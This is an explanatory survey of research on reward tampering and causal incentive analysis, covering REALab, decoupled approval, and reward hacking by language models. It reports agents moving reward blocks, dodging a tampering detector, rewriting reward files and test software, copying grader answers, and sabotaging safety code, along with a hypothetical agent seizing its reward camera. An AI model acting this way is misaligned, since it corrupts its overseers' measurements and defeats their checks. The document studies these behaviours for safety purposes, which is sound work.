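The simplest remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite their own code. A standard agent choosing at time k adds up the rewards that later functions will assign. Schmidhuber's agent predicts the future states and scores them all with the function it has now:

$$\text{standard: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad\text{current function: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

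The agent can't influence Θ_k, which is already fixed when it acts, and changing a later function no longer adds directly to the score.

If the user corrects the reward function halfway through, an agent that has been pushing rocks into the goal will start pushing them out. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency, and what happens depends on whether the agent plans for it.

An agent that does plan for changes to its reward function knows that a different function tomorrow would make it act differently tomorrow, which is bad by today's standard. One path through the reward function therefore remains, from today's action to tomorrow's function, then to tomorrow's action, the state of the world and today's score. In the grid, this agent collects rocks and avoids both the user and the parameter squares. It doesn't rewrite its reward function, but it preserves the designers' mistake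 and gets an intended reward of −2.

The alternative is an agent that plans as if it will always follow its current reward function, even though it won't. This removes the remaining path. The agent sets off to collect rocks and meets the user on the direct route. The user corrects its reward function, and it collects the diamond. The same method makes Q-learning ignore interruptions, and Everitt and colleagues cite Orseau and Armstrong's work for it.

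The good result in the grid depends on where the user is standing. This agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction, and it won't protect its reward function against accidents or hackers. Everitt and Hutter had already noted two further problems in 2018. If the agent builds helpers, correcting the agent doesn't correct them. An agent that has worked out that people object to stealing may also steal anyway if its present reward function doesn't yet penalise it, whereas an agent that planned for the correction might never start.

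The proofs also need assumptions, which appear in the diagram as missing arrows. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. Otherwise an agent might rewrite its function to convince others that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not later versions of itself. For the agent that plans for changes, the reward function must carry no information about what will happen next, or the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues say these assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling.

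In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report a small test based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the player can change the rules by pushing words around the grid. The rule initially rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks. The standard agent learned to change the rule by pushing the reward word, and then collect rocks. It earned more observed reward than an agent that used the current rule, but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

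The second agent had learned separate sets of values for rocks and diamonds, and it followed whichever set the current rule named. This works when the designers can list the possible rewards in advance and tell the agent how to read the rule. The paper predicted that agents that plan with an explicit model of the world would be fairly easy to convert, and that others would be harder.

### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

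Another approach, direct learning, has the agent maximise the intended reward, which it can't see, and treat what the user says or does as evidence about that reward. Tampering with the evidence doesn't change the intended reward. Under assumptions like those above, the agent's only instrumental goal regarding the evidence is to make it more informative. In the grid, the agent goes straight to the user.

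This gives the agent a reason to seek correction, but pursuing better information can also cause harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. The designers must also specify how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relationship from data. If they specify the relationship incorrectly, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

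The counterfactual method from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* avoids that specification. In the grid, the agent would predict which reward function it would have had if it had walked to the user and stayed there, and maximise that function. The prediction can take a lot of computation, and the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the hypothetical case.

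Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn its reward in one of these ways, but would plan as if the learning process will never change. If the learning goes wrong, the agent would then have no reason to resist the user replacing it with a fixed reward function.

### False inputs to a correct reward function

An agent can still feed false information to a reward function without changing the function itself. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds onto its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four visible squares with these pictures and then going to look at the goal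 area. Judging the future by the current reward function doesn't help, because that function counts the pictures as diamonds.

One solution is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably does the task, the reward function could reward only that sequence. In the grid, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and stops. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but anyone able to write it could program the actions directly. A practical version would have to detect success however the agent achieved it.

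Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world. If an agent sticks a picture of diamonds on its lens, keeping track of the real diamonds still helps it predict what it will see after removing the picture. An agent that keeps track of the real ones gets no reward for the fakes.

This moves the difficulty to interpreting the agent's beliefs. Suppose one model writes 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model writes the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour. The agent may therefore have an instrumental goal of preserving its model, unless it plans as if the model will never change. Even then, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, which is hard when the model is a large neural network. Otherwise, the agent can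 game the reward function by entering belief states that the function misreads.

| Remedy | What it removes from the diagram | Effect on correction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, planning for changes | Direct path from later reward functions to the score | Agent resists it | Locks in early mistakes |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | Also the path through the agent's own later actions | Agent neither resists nor seeks it | Leaves the function open to accidents and hackers |
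| Direct learning | Path from the user's data to the reward, except through what the agent learns | Agent seeks it, but may dismiss it | Designers must specify what the data mean |
| Counterfactual reward function | Path from the actual reward function to the reward, except through what the agent learns | Agent ignores some real corrections | Needs good counterfactual predictions |
| Belief-based reward | Path from observations to the reward, except through beliefs | Depends on the other remedies used with it | Reward function must read the beliefs correctly |

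### REALab: a reward made of blocks

Everitt and colleagues worked with proofs and toy grids, and called for tests with practical learning algorithms. In ordinary simulators an agent can't tamper with its reward, because the reward arrives through a channel outside the simulated world. At DeepMind, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a three-dimensional environment without such a channel. The agent collects apples in a room, and two blocks in the same room store its reward as the distance between them along one axis.

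At each step, the program sets the second block's position relative to where the first block started, but the agent's reading uses the blocks' current positions. Suppose the first block starts at 0 and the reward is 1, so the second block sits at 1. If the agent drags the first block to −50, the reading becomes 51, and every later reading will also be 50 too high. Moving the second block makes only one reading wrong, because the program puts it back at the next step.

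The designers can measure tampering as the difference between the value written and the value read. This measure doesn't distinguish deliberate tampering from clumsiness, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. They also assume that the feedback would be correct if nobody tampered with it, which excludes gaming from the experiment.

### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used REALab to test a new remedy for tampering. Everitt was an author of both this paper and the REALab paper, and all the authors were at DeepMind. The agents learn from approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that takes all its consequences into account. An agent then only has to choose the highest-rated action at each step, without planning ahead. Later work developed this approach further.

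If the supervisor rates the same action that the agent takes, the agent still has an incentive to tamper, because the action can corrupt its own rating. The remedy is to draw two actions independently from the same policy. The agent takes one, a, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, k. It learns only from the rating of k.

Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions. The good action has a true approval of 1. The tampering action has a true approval of 0, but taking it adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. An ordinary approval agent receives 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent currently takes each action half the time, tampering raises its ratings by 5 on average, whichever action the rating is for. It receives an average of 6 for the good action and 5 for tampering, so it shifts towards the good one.

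The general proof is short. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval and c the amount that tampering adds. A policy-gradient method moves the policy's parameters θ by an amount proportional to the rating times the gradient of log π(k | s), and on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

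The last factor is always zero, so the corruption drops out. Splitting off c this way is valid only because the agent drew k independently of the action that caused the corruption.

Independent draws were not enough for Q-learning. As the policy changes during training, the agent tends to ask about the tampering action in the same periods in which it often takes it. The policy is a common cause of both, as in the fork from the forecast example, and this makes tampering look good even though the question has no effect on the rating. Uesato and colleagues fixed this by giving more weight to the answers to rarely asked questions. In 100 runs of the two-action example, the corrected algorithm favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. The uncorrected algorithm did so in 15 runs, and the algorithm without decoupling did so in none.

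In the main REALab experiment, small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the written and read values ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |
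| Standard, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is the baseline. The standard agent that read its reward from the blocks went straight to them and ignored the apples. Ordinary approval agents collected apples until their route took them close to a block, then picked it up or threw it. Decoupling brought the policy-gradient agent down to the baseline and the Q-learning agent most of the way there.

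The detector's failure may be the most useful result for anyone who hopes to detect and stop tampering. The detector, a neural network, penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode when it was more than 50% confident. It missed no tampering by a standard agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent that trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

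These results come from two training runs per agent. Scores varied little between runs, except that tampering by the standard agents varied by 20% across three runs. The supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that people could give such ratings. Decoupling makes rating harder for people because they have to judge actions that the agent never takes.

The proof also assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally. An assistant violates this assumption if it persuades its user to like one thing and then asks about that thing. Uesato and colleagues call such behavior "self-aggrandizing actions" and concede that the assumption is too strong for many real settings. REALab was a fairly easy test because its blocks can only shift numbers up or down. Kumar and colleagues therefore argue that failure in REALab should make developers very wary, but that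 success there doesn't show that a method is safe elsewhere.

### Was the solved problem the easy one?

When the 2019 paper appeared, some alignment researchers objected that it spent many pages on an old idea. Abram Demski had already divided wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. People had known for years that an agent solves the easy problem by judging plans with its current reward function. In the hard problem, the agent manipulates the source of its feedback, such as the person who trains it.

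Everitt accepted the comparison. In his terms, the easy problem is tampering with the reward function, the hard one is tampering with feedback, and false inputs fit neither. He said that the solutions were scattered across papers that used different formalisms, that many reinforcement learning researchers found them surprising, and that the diagrams showed which path each remedy removes. That is a reasonable defence of the paper as a synthesis, but the critics were right that the difficulty lies in feedback tampering. The paper offers direct learning, which needs a correct account of human behaviour, and the counterfactual method, which needs good predictions about a situation that never occurred.

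Another critic objected that the model neatly labels the part of the world that holds the reward function, whereas in reality the actions that affect an agent's goals are a messy subset of all its actions. Everitt replied that the labels are for the analyst, and that the agent only needs to be able to query its reward function. This works when the reward function is a program that somebody can call, but less well when it is a company's survey process or a person's mood.

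### Does a trained agent seek reward at all?

All of this analysis assumes that training produces an agent that pursues its objective. Alex Turner disputed this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so an agent that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may come to care about rubbish and bins. A tendency to tamper is not strengthened unless the agent happens to try tampering during training. An agent that understood its situation might also avoid tampering because it would change what the agent cares about.

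The REALab experiments support part of Turner's argument. When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents never explored enough to discover tampering, so Kumar and colleagues had to move the blocks closer. Once agents could discover it by chance, the standard ones learned to do little else. The argument therefore seems strongest where tampering is hard to find by accident, and weaker for systems that try many things in an environment where they can reach the scoring code.

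Uesato and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They defined an algorithm's incentives by the policies that its updates favour, without assuming that the agent maximises anything. Their two versions of Q-learning learned different behaviour from the same feedback. The objective alone therefore doesn't always predict what a system will do, which limits what an influence diagram can show.

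Hutter, by contrast, later argued that the danger is greater than a diagram suggests. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. From its experience, the agent cannot tell whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. A capable agent would find it worthwhile to test this, for instance by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. The test would favour the second hypothesis, giving the agent a reason to take lasting control of what the camera sees.

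The argument requires an agent that plans well under uncertainty, has no strong built-in preference for the box hypothesis, can experiment with little loss and has enough freedom of action to succeed. It applies to agents that must infer their reward from a signal. An agent that can query a reward function directly doesn't face that uncertainty, but the paper in front of the camera would still give the function a false input, so the designers would also need something like Hibbard's belief-based reward. Cohen and Turner also describe different systems. Cohen's agent reasons explicitly about where its reward comes from, while Turner's has habits that reward strengthened in the past.

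### Gaming and tampering in language models

Language models that write and run code often work on the same computer as the program that grades them. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to a file that appeared to compute the model's reward. The model rewrote the file to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. Learning to game tasks had led the model to tamper with its reward, though rarely, without any training in tampering.

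By 2025, similar behaviour was appearing without such a curriculum. METR, which tests AI systems, was founded by Elizabeth Barnes, a co-author of DeepMind's first paper on incentive diagrams. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR thought this was probably because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks.

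"Reward hacking" covers both gaming and tampering, which the 2019 definitions help to separate. A model is gaming if it writes a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers, because the tests still run as the designers intended. It is also gaming if it finds the grader's stored answer and copies it. A model that rewrites the timer so that a slow program appears fast is giving the scoring function a false input. If it patches the testing software to report that every test has passed, it has tampered with the function itself. METR saw models copy stored answers and alter the scoring code or the timer.

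These models were trying to score well on a test, but their scores weren't being used to train them. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, studied cheating during training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where it could cheat. The tricks included ending the program early with a code that signals success, and patching the test software to report passes. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also got worse in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

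The diagrams predicted the first part, because the model's actions could affect its reward through the test software. They don't explain the sabotage, which earned the model no reward. In line with Turner's account, training had strengthened something broader than the pursuit of a score.

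## Four kinds of incentive and how to read them from a diagram, 2019 to 2021

The work on reward tampering used a then-new graphical test for whether an agent could have an instrumental goal of changing something. Between 2019 and 2021, Everitt, Carey and their co-authors developed four such tests. Each test checks whether the arrows in a diagram allow a particular kind of incentive for a given variable.

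### Two preprints and a merger

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls talking with Everitt at FHI in 2019 about whether Pearl's causal models could help with AI safety. DeepMind released its first preprint on the subject in February 2019, and the acknowledgements in a later version list Carey, Langlois and Armstrong for discussions or comments on drafts.

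In that preprint, Everitt and colleagues defined two incentives. An agent has an "observation incentive" for a variable if it could get more utility by observing the variable before deciding. It has an "intervention incentive" if it could get more utility by setting the variable. Decision analysts already knew these gains in utility as the value of information and the value of control.

The second preprint, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, came out in January 2020. Its equal first authors were Carey, who gave Oxford as an affiliation, and Langlois, who gave DeepMind, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that the 2019 definitions "overstate the incentives shaping an agent's policy" because they include things the agent can't do. A chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no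 way to bring that about. A pilot whose altitude sensors have failed for good would still like to know the altitude, but can't act on it. They therefore defined two narrower incentives, one for what an agent will actually respond to and one for what it will use its decision to influence.

The DeepMind authors had seen part of the problem and avoided the phrase "control incentive" because they thought it should apply only to variables an agent can influence.

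*Agent Incentives*, the AAAI paper of February 2021, combined all four concepts and renamed three of them. Everitt, Carey and Langlois contributed equally, and Ortega and Legg were the other authors.

| Name in *Agent Incentives* | Name in the preprints | Question about a variable X |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observation incentive (2019) | Could the agent do better by observing X before deciding? |
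| Response incentive | Response incentive (2020) | Does every optimal policy change its decision in reaction to some change in X? |
| Value of control | Intervention incentive (2019) | Could the agent do better by setting X itself? |
| Instrumental control incentive | Control incentive (2020) | Does the decision affect utility by way of X under every optimal policy? |

A DeepMind preprint introduced the two older concepts to the theory, and a preprint that an Oxford researcher co-led introduced the two new ones.

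Carey, then a research fellow at FHI, and Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group around the time of the merger. FHI dates the founding to late 2020, while Carey's CV gives 2021. The group aimed to study incentives with causal models and apply the results to AI safety. Its first papers were *Agent Incentives*, the journal version of the reward tampering study, Langlois and Everitt's work on overrides, and a paper on games between several agents. Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that they wanted a formal theory because training schemes often shape incentives in ways that surprise the designers.

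### The model underneath the diagram

The formal definitions of the four incentives use the structural causal influence model, which Carey and Langlois's preprint introduced:

$$\mathcal M=\langle \mathcal G,\mathcal E,F,P\rangle$$

Here G is the diagram and E contains one random input for each variable. F contains a function for every variable except the decision, which computes the variable from its parents and its random input. P gives the probabilities of the random inputs, which are independent. The policy π supplies the missing function, and can use the decision's random input if the agent randomises. Given a policy, one draw ε of the random inputs determines every variable in the model.

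Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects the students' test results both directly and by changing how many students attend, and the test results are the lecturer's utility. Attendance also depends on illness and on the number of graduate students in the class. The lecturer knows how many graduate students there are, but not who will be ill, and has also just read the reviews of a recent paper.

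X_d is the value that X would take if the decision were d. If A is attendance, A_online is the attendance the lecture would have if it were online. The nested expression U_{A_online} is the test result if attendance took that value but the lecture was not online, so the students stay at home and have nothing to watch. No real lecture produces this combination, but the functions in F still determine the test result.

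Older versions of influence diagrams could answer some of these questions, but they required only the variables downstream of the decision to be deterministic functions. The new model requires this of every variable, because a response incentive depends on what happens upstream of the decision.

The tests use only the diagram G, and many different choices of F and P fit the same diagram. A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one of those choices produces it. A graphical test is *sound* if, whenever its answer is negative, no model with that diagram has the incentive. It is *complete* if, whenever its answer is positive, at least one model with that diagram has the incentive, so no other test that uses only the arrows can correctly rule out more cases. All four tests are sound and complete for problems with one decision, but problems with several decisions are harder.

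### Value of information

A variable X has value of information if the best policy that can observe X gets more expected utility than the best policy that can't. X must not be downstream of the decision, since the agent can't observe the result of a choice before making it.

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system can't observe directly, but it gets a step count from a fitness tracker. Suppose, for illustration, that the user is active on half of all days, and that the system gets a utility of 1 for a recommendation that matches the activity and 0 otherwise. The step count indicates the right level 80% of the time. The system then scores 0.8 with the step count and 0.5 without it, so the step count is worth 0.3. Observing the activity itself would raise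 the score from 0.8 to 1, so this observation would be worth another 0.2. The tracker also calculates a rough walking distance from the step count alone, which is worth nothing to a system that already has the step count.

The graphical test uses d-separation. A diagram admits value of information for X exactly when

$$X \not\perp U\cap \text{Desc}(D)\;\mid\;\{D\}\cup \text{Pa}_D\setminus\{X\}$$

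X must have an open route to some utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. An open route runs from the step count back to physical activity and forward to fitness. Every route from the walking distance passes through the step count, which the system observes, so all are closed.

Soundness is the easier half to prove. If every route is closed, learning X doesn't change the expected utility of any decision, so the agent can do equally well without it. Researchers in decision analysis had published proofs of this by 2001. The 2019 preprint added completeness, which requires showing that any open route can carry useful information.

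A route through a collider is the least obvious case. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing a coin flip, B, and X is the result of a second, unrelated flip. The agent observes only Z, which indicates whether the two coins match. Either Z or X alone leaves the agent with a 50% chance of guessing B, but together they determine it. Observing X as well as Z therefore raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 1, even though X neither affects B nor depends on it.

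An observation is *requisite* if it passes the test and nonrequisite if it fails. Deleting the information links from all the nonrequisite observations produces the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. In the tracker example, this removes the link from the walking distance and keeps the one from the step count. An agent can always make an optimal decision using only the remaining links. Earlier researchers deleted nonrequisite links to speed up the search for good policies. Incentive analysis uses the minimal reduction in two of its other tests.

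Knowing that a variable has value of information is also useful when the agent can't observe it. The agent may infer the variable from what it does observe, as the calorie system infers activity from steps. If the diagram is only an approximation, the agent may also find a way to observe the variable directly, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

### Response incentives and unfair predictions

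A policy responds to X if, for some setting of the random inputs, changing X by intervention would change the decision. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to it:

$$\forall \pi^*\;\;\exists x,\varepsilon:\quad D_x(\varepsilon)\neq D(\varepsilon)$$

The intervention comes after the agent has chosen its policy, so the agent can't change its policy to suit it. Response incentives can be welcome. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of an AI system that should switch off when somebody tells it to.

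A diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. If there is no such path, X can reach the decision only through observations that some optimal policy ignores, and that policy never responds to X. To prove the converse, it is enough to find one model where every optimal policy responds to X. For example, X could be the power supply to a sensor that shows the agent a coin flip it must match. The power is always on, but if somebody cut it, the sensor would show tails however the coin landed, and the agent's decision would change whenever the coin landed heads.

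*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The model's utility is its accuracy. In this example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education determines the grade. Gender affects none of these.

The link from the school to the prediction is requisite because an open path runs from the school through education to the grade, but the link from gender is not. The minimal reduction therefore contains a path from race through the school to the prediction, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

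Suppose, for example, that students from one school average 70 and students from the other average 60, regardless of race. The most accurate predictions are then 70 and 60. Suppose also that one student at the second school would have gone to the first if their race had been different and the rest of their background the same. The prediction for that student would then have been 70 instead of 60. The prediction depends on race even though the predictor never sees it and would be no more accurate if it did.

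This dependence violates counterfactual fairness, a standard that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if, for everyone the system might assess, changing A by intervention would leave the probability of each decision unchanged:

$$P(D_{a'}=d\mid \text{pa}_D,a)=P(D=d\mid \text{pa}_D,a)$$

Here a is the person's actual attribute, a′ is any alternative, and pa_D is what the system observed about the person. Carey and colleagues proved that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to A if and only if there is no response incentive on A. Kusner's group had already shown that a decision can be unfair in this sense only if the attribute is upstream of it. That result doesn't rule out unfairness with respect to gender in the university's case, because gender is one of the inputs. By the new theorem, however,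 the predictor can ignore gender without losing accuracy. With race, the university has to choose between accuracy and this kind of fairness. Withholding the school from the predictor would remove the response incentive but make the predictions worse.

Designers can thus examine a training method before they have trained any particular model. But some critics think counterfactual fairness is too strict a standard, because an influence that passes through a legitimate factor may be harmless.

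The 2019 preprint had taken a different approach, using a dispute about admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Berkeley admitted men at a higher rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department, one to fit the right number of students into each department and the other to skew its intake towards one sex. The arrows from gender to admission are the same in both diagrams, but only the second university gains from knowing an applicant's gender. On this view, the test for unfair treatment is whether the attribute, here gender, has value of information.

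The two tests can give different results. In the grade example, race has a response incentive but no value of information, because knowing the school already provides all the information about the grade that race could add. The 2020 preprint suggested combining the tests, so that a decision problem encourages unfairness only if an attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. Under that rule, the grade prediction problem doesn't encourage unfairness, even though the optimal predictions are counterfactually unfair. The combined rule detects systems that use their inputs as a stand-in for race, while counterfactual fairness detects any dependence on race. A university can't determine from the graph alone which of these it should worry about.

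### Value of control

X has value of control if the agent could get more expected utility by choosing how X behaves:

$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb E_\pi[U]\;<\;\max_{\pi,\,g}\mathbb E_\pi[U_{g}]$$

Here g is a new function that determines X from its existing parents and random input, as if someone had reprogrammed X to benefit the agent. The definition uses a function because sometimes no fixed value of X would help. If the step count were set to 8,000 every day, it would carry no information about the user's activity, and the calorie system's score would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. But if the step count were made perfectly accurate, the score would rise to 1.

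The diagram admits value of control for X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. Without one, an agent that ignores its nonrequisite observations gets the same utility whatever value X takes. With one, controlling X can be useful in two ways. Physical activity has a path to fitness that bypasses the system's decision, so making the user exercise would raise fitness directly. The tracker's firmware has a path only through the step count and the decision, so improving it would help by giving the system better information.

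Some variables are useful to observe even though changing them would not help. Dirty gym clothes are evidence that somebody has exercised, and the calorie system could use that evidence, but making the clothes dirty would not make anyone fitter.

### Instrumental control incentives

Value of control is a poor predictor of behaviour if the agent has no wizard. To find out what an agent uses its own decision to influence, Carey and colleagues ask what would happen to its utility if X alone behaved as though the agent had decided differently. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is something the agent might observe, pa_D, and an alternative decision d for which

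$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \text{pa}_D]\;\neq\;\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[U\mid \text{pa}_D]$$

Statisticians use the same quantity, the natural indirect effect, to measure how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate variable.

Everitt and colleagues also explain this by imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

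This test is the simplest of the four, and its proof is short. The diagram admits the incentive exactly when there is a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X or ends at X. If the decision can't affect X, then X_d is the same as X, and the two expectations are equal. They are also equal if X can't affect utility. If there is a path, we can build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets 1, but the utility would be 0 if X behaved as though the decision had been 0.

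The lecturer's diagram gives different answers for different variables. "Yes" means that the diagram admits the incentive.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of graduate students (known) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Student illness (unknown) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviews of the lecturer's paper (known) | No | No | No | No |
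| Attendance | Not applicable | No | Yes | Yes |

The lecturer would like to know about illness and prevent it, but can do neither, so illness doesn't affect the decision. The 2019 definitions could not express this.

A safety proposal by Armstrong illustrates the same distinction. Suppose a question-answering system is rewarded for correct answers. If investors trust it, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt may come true because they withdraw their money. The path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward gives the system a reason to make such self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" flips a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the reward is 1 or −1 depending on whether it was right.

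The diagram for heads lacks the arrows into the reward, and the diagram for tails lacks the arrow from the answer to the world, so neither admits an instrumental control incentive. On tails, control over the world would still be valuable to the system, but it has no means of control.

### The recommender in numbers

The system that chooses posts to win clicks has both halves of the path, since posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect clicks. To see the size of the effect, suppose the system can show either a political post or an apolitical one, and that a political post polarises the user. The click probabilities are:

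| Post | User polarised | User not polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Apolitical | Does not arise | 0.5 |

The system maximises clicks, so it shows the political post and gets 0.8. For the nested counterfactual, keep the political post but let the user's opinions be what they would have been after an apolitical one. The user is then not polarised, and the click probability is

$$\mathbb E[U_{O_{\text{apolitical}}}]=0.4 \qquad\text{against}\qquad \mathbb E[U]=0.8$$

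where O stands for the influenced opinions. The two numbers differ, and showing the political post is the only optimal policy, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Half of the post's clicks depend on having changed the user.

Designers can't do much about the arrow from posts to opinions, but they choose the objective. Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. The political post then scores 0.4, because the prediction assumes a user who hasn't been polarised. The apolitical post scores 0.5, so the system shows it. The influenced opinions no longer have a path to utility, so the diagram no longer admits the incentive. The drawback for the platform is that actual clicks fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

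The redesign works only if the predictions leave out the effect of changed opinions. A model trained on ordinary records would predict that political posts get clicks 80% of the time, because the users in those records were polarised when they clicked, and the system would go back to showing political posts. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one that learns from users who each saw a single post. These should help if opinions shift gradually over many posts, but they would fail in the example above, where one post polarises the user before the click.

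This is an example of a general problem with proxies. If the objective contains a variable that is correlated with the user's opinions, the system may make the same choices as before, even though the diagram has no path through the opinions themselves.

Removing the incentive also doesn't remove the influence. If an unpolarised user would click a political post with probability 0.6, the redesigned system will show it, and the user will end up polarised as a side effect. Carey's thesis extends *Agent Incentives* with the impact incentive to describe such cases. This concept covers an agent's influence on a variable whether or not the influence helps the agent.

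### Where the method stops

The analyst needs to know the diagram. Everitt and colleagues note that a situation's rough structure is often easier to guess than its probabilities, and suggest analyzing several diagrams when the structure is in doubt. For instrumental control incentives, an extra arrow can only raise a false alarm, but a missing arrow can hide a real incentive. Missing arrows are to be expected with a capable system. In *Super Mario World*, for example, a player who enters the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to rewrite its score, but few people drawing the game's diagram would have included an arrow for that.

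The tests also give only a yes or no answer. If an unpolarised user clicked political posts with probability 0.79 instead of 0.4, polarisation would add only 0.01 and the system would show the political post anyway, but there would still be an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The definition also ignores direction. If polarisation reduced clicks on political posts from 0.8 to 0.6, the system would still choose them over apolitical posts at 0.5. The definition would count this as an incentive because its two sides would differ, even though the system would do better if its posts didn't change opinions.

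Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a related definition that handles these cases better. They ask whether the agent would choose differently if its decision had no effect on the variable. With the original numbers it would, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, but with 0.79 in place of 0.4 it wouldn't. Their definition leads to the same graphical test, though, so this distinction can't be read from the arrows alone either.

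Every definition refers to optimal policies. The 2019 preprint calls perfect rationality "almost always unrealistic", but justifies assuming it as the limit that more intelligent systems approach. Optimal policies are a reasonable guide to the direction in which training pushes a system, but much weaker evidence about any particular system. For example, a recommender that has never recommended a political post won't have learned how much reward polarisation brings. The single-decision tests can also miss incentives that arise when several learning processes adapt to one another.

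As with d-separation, a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one is present. Christopher Meek had shown that if a graph permits two variables to be dependent, almost all choices of probabilities make them dependent. Everitt and colleagues thought this result would probably extend to incentives, and hoped to use it to say more about when an incentive is present.

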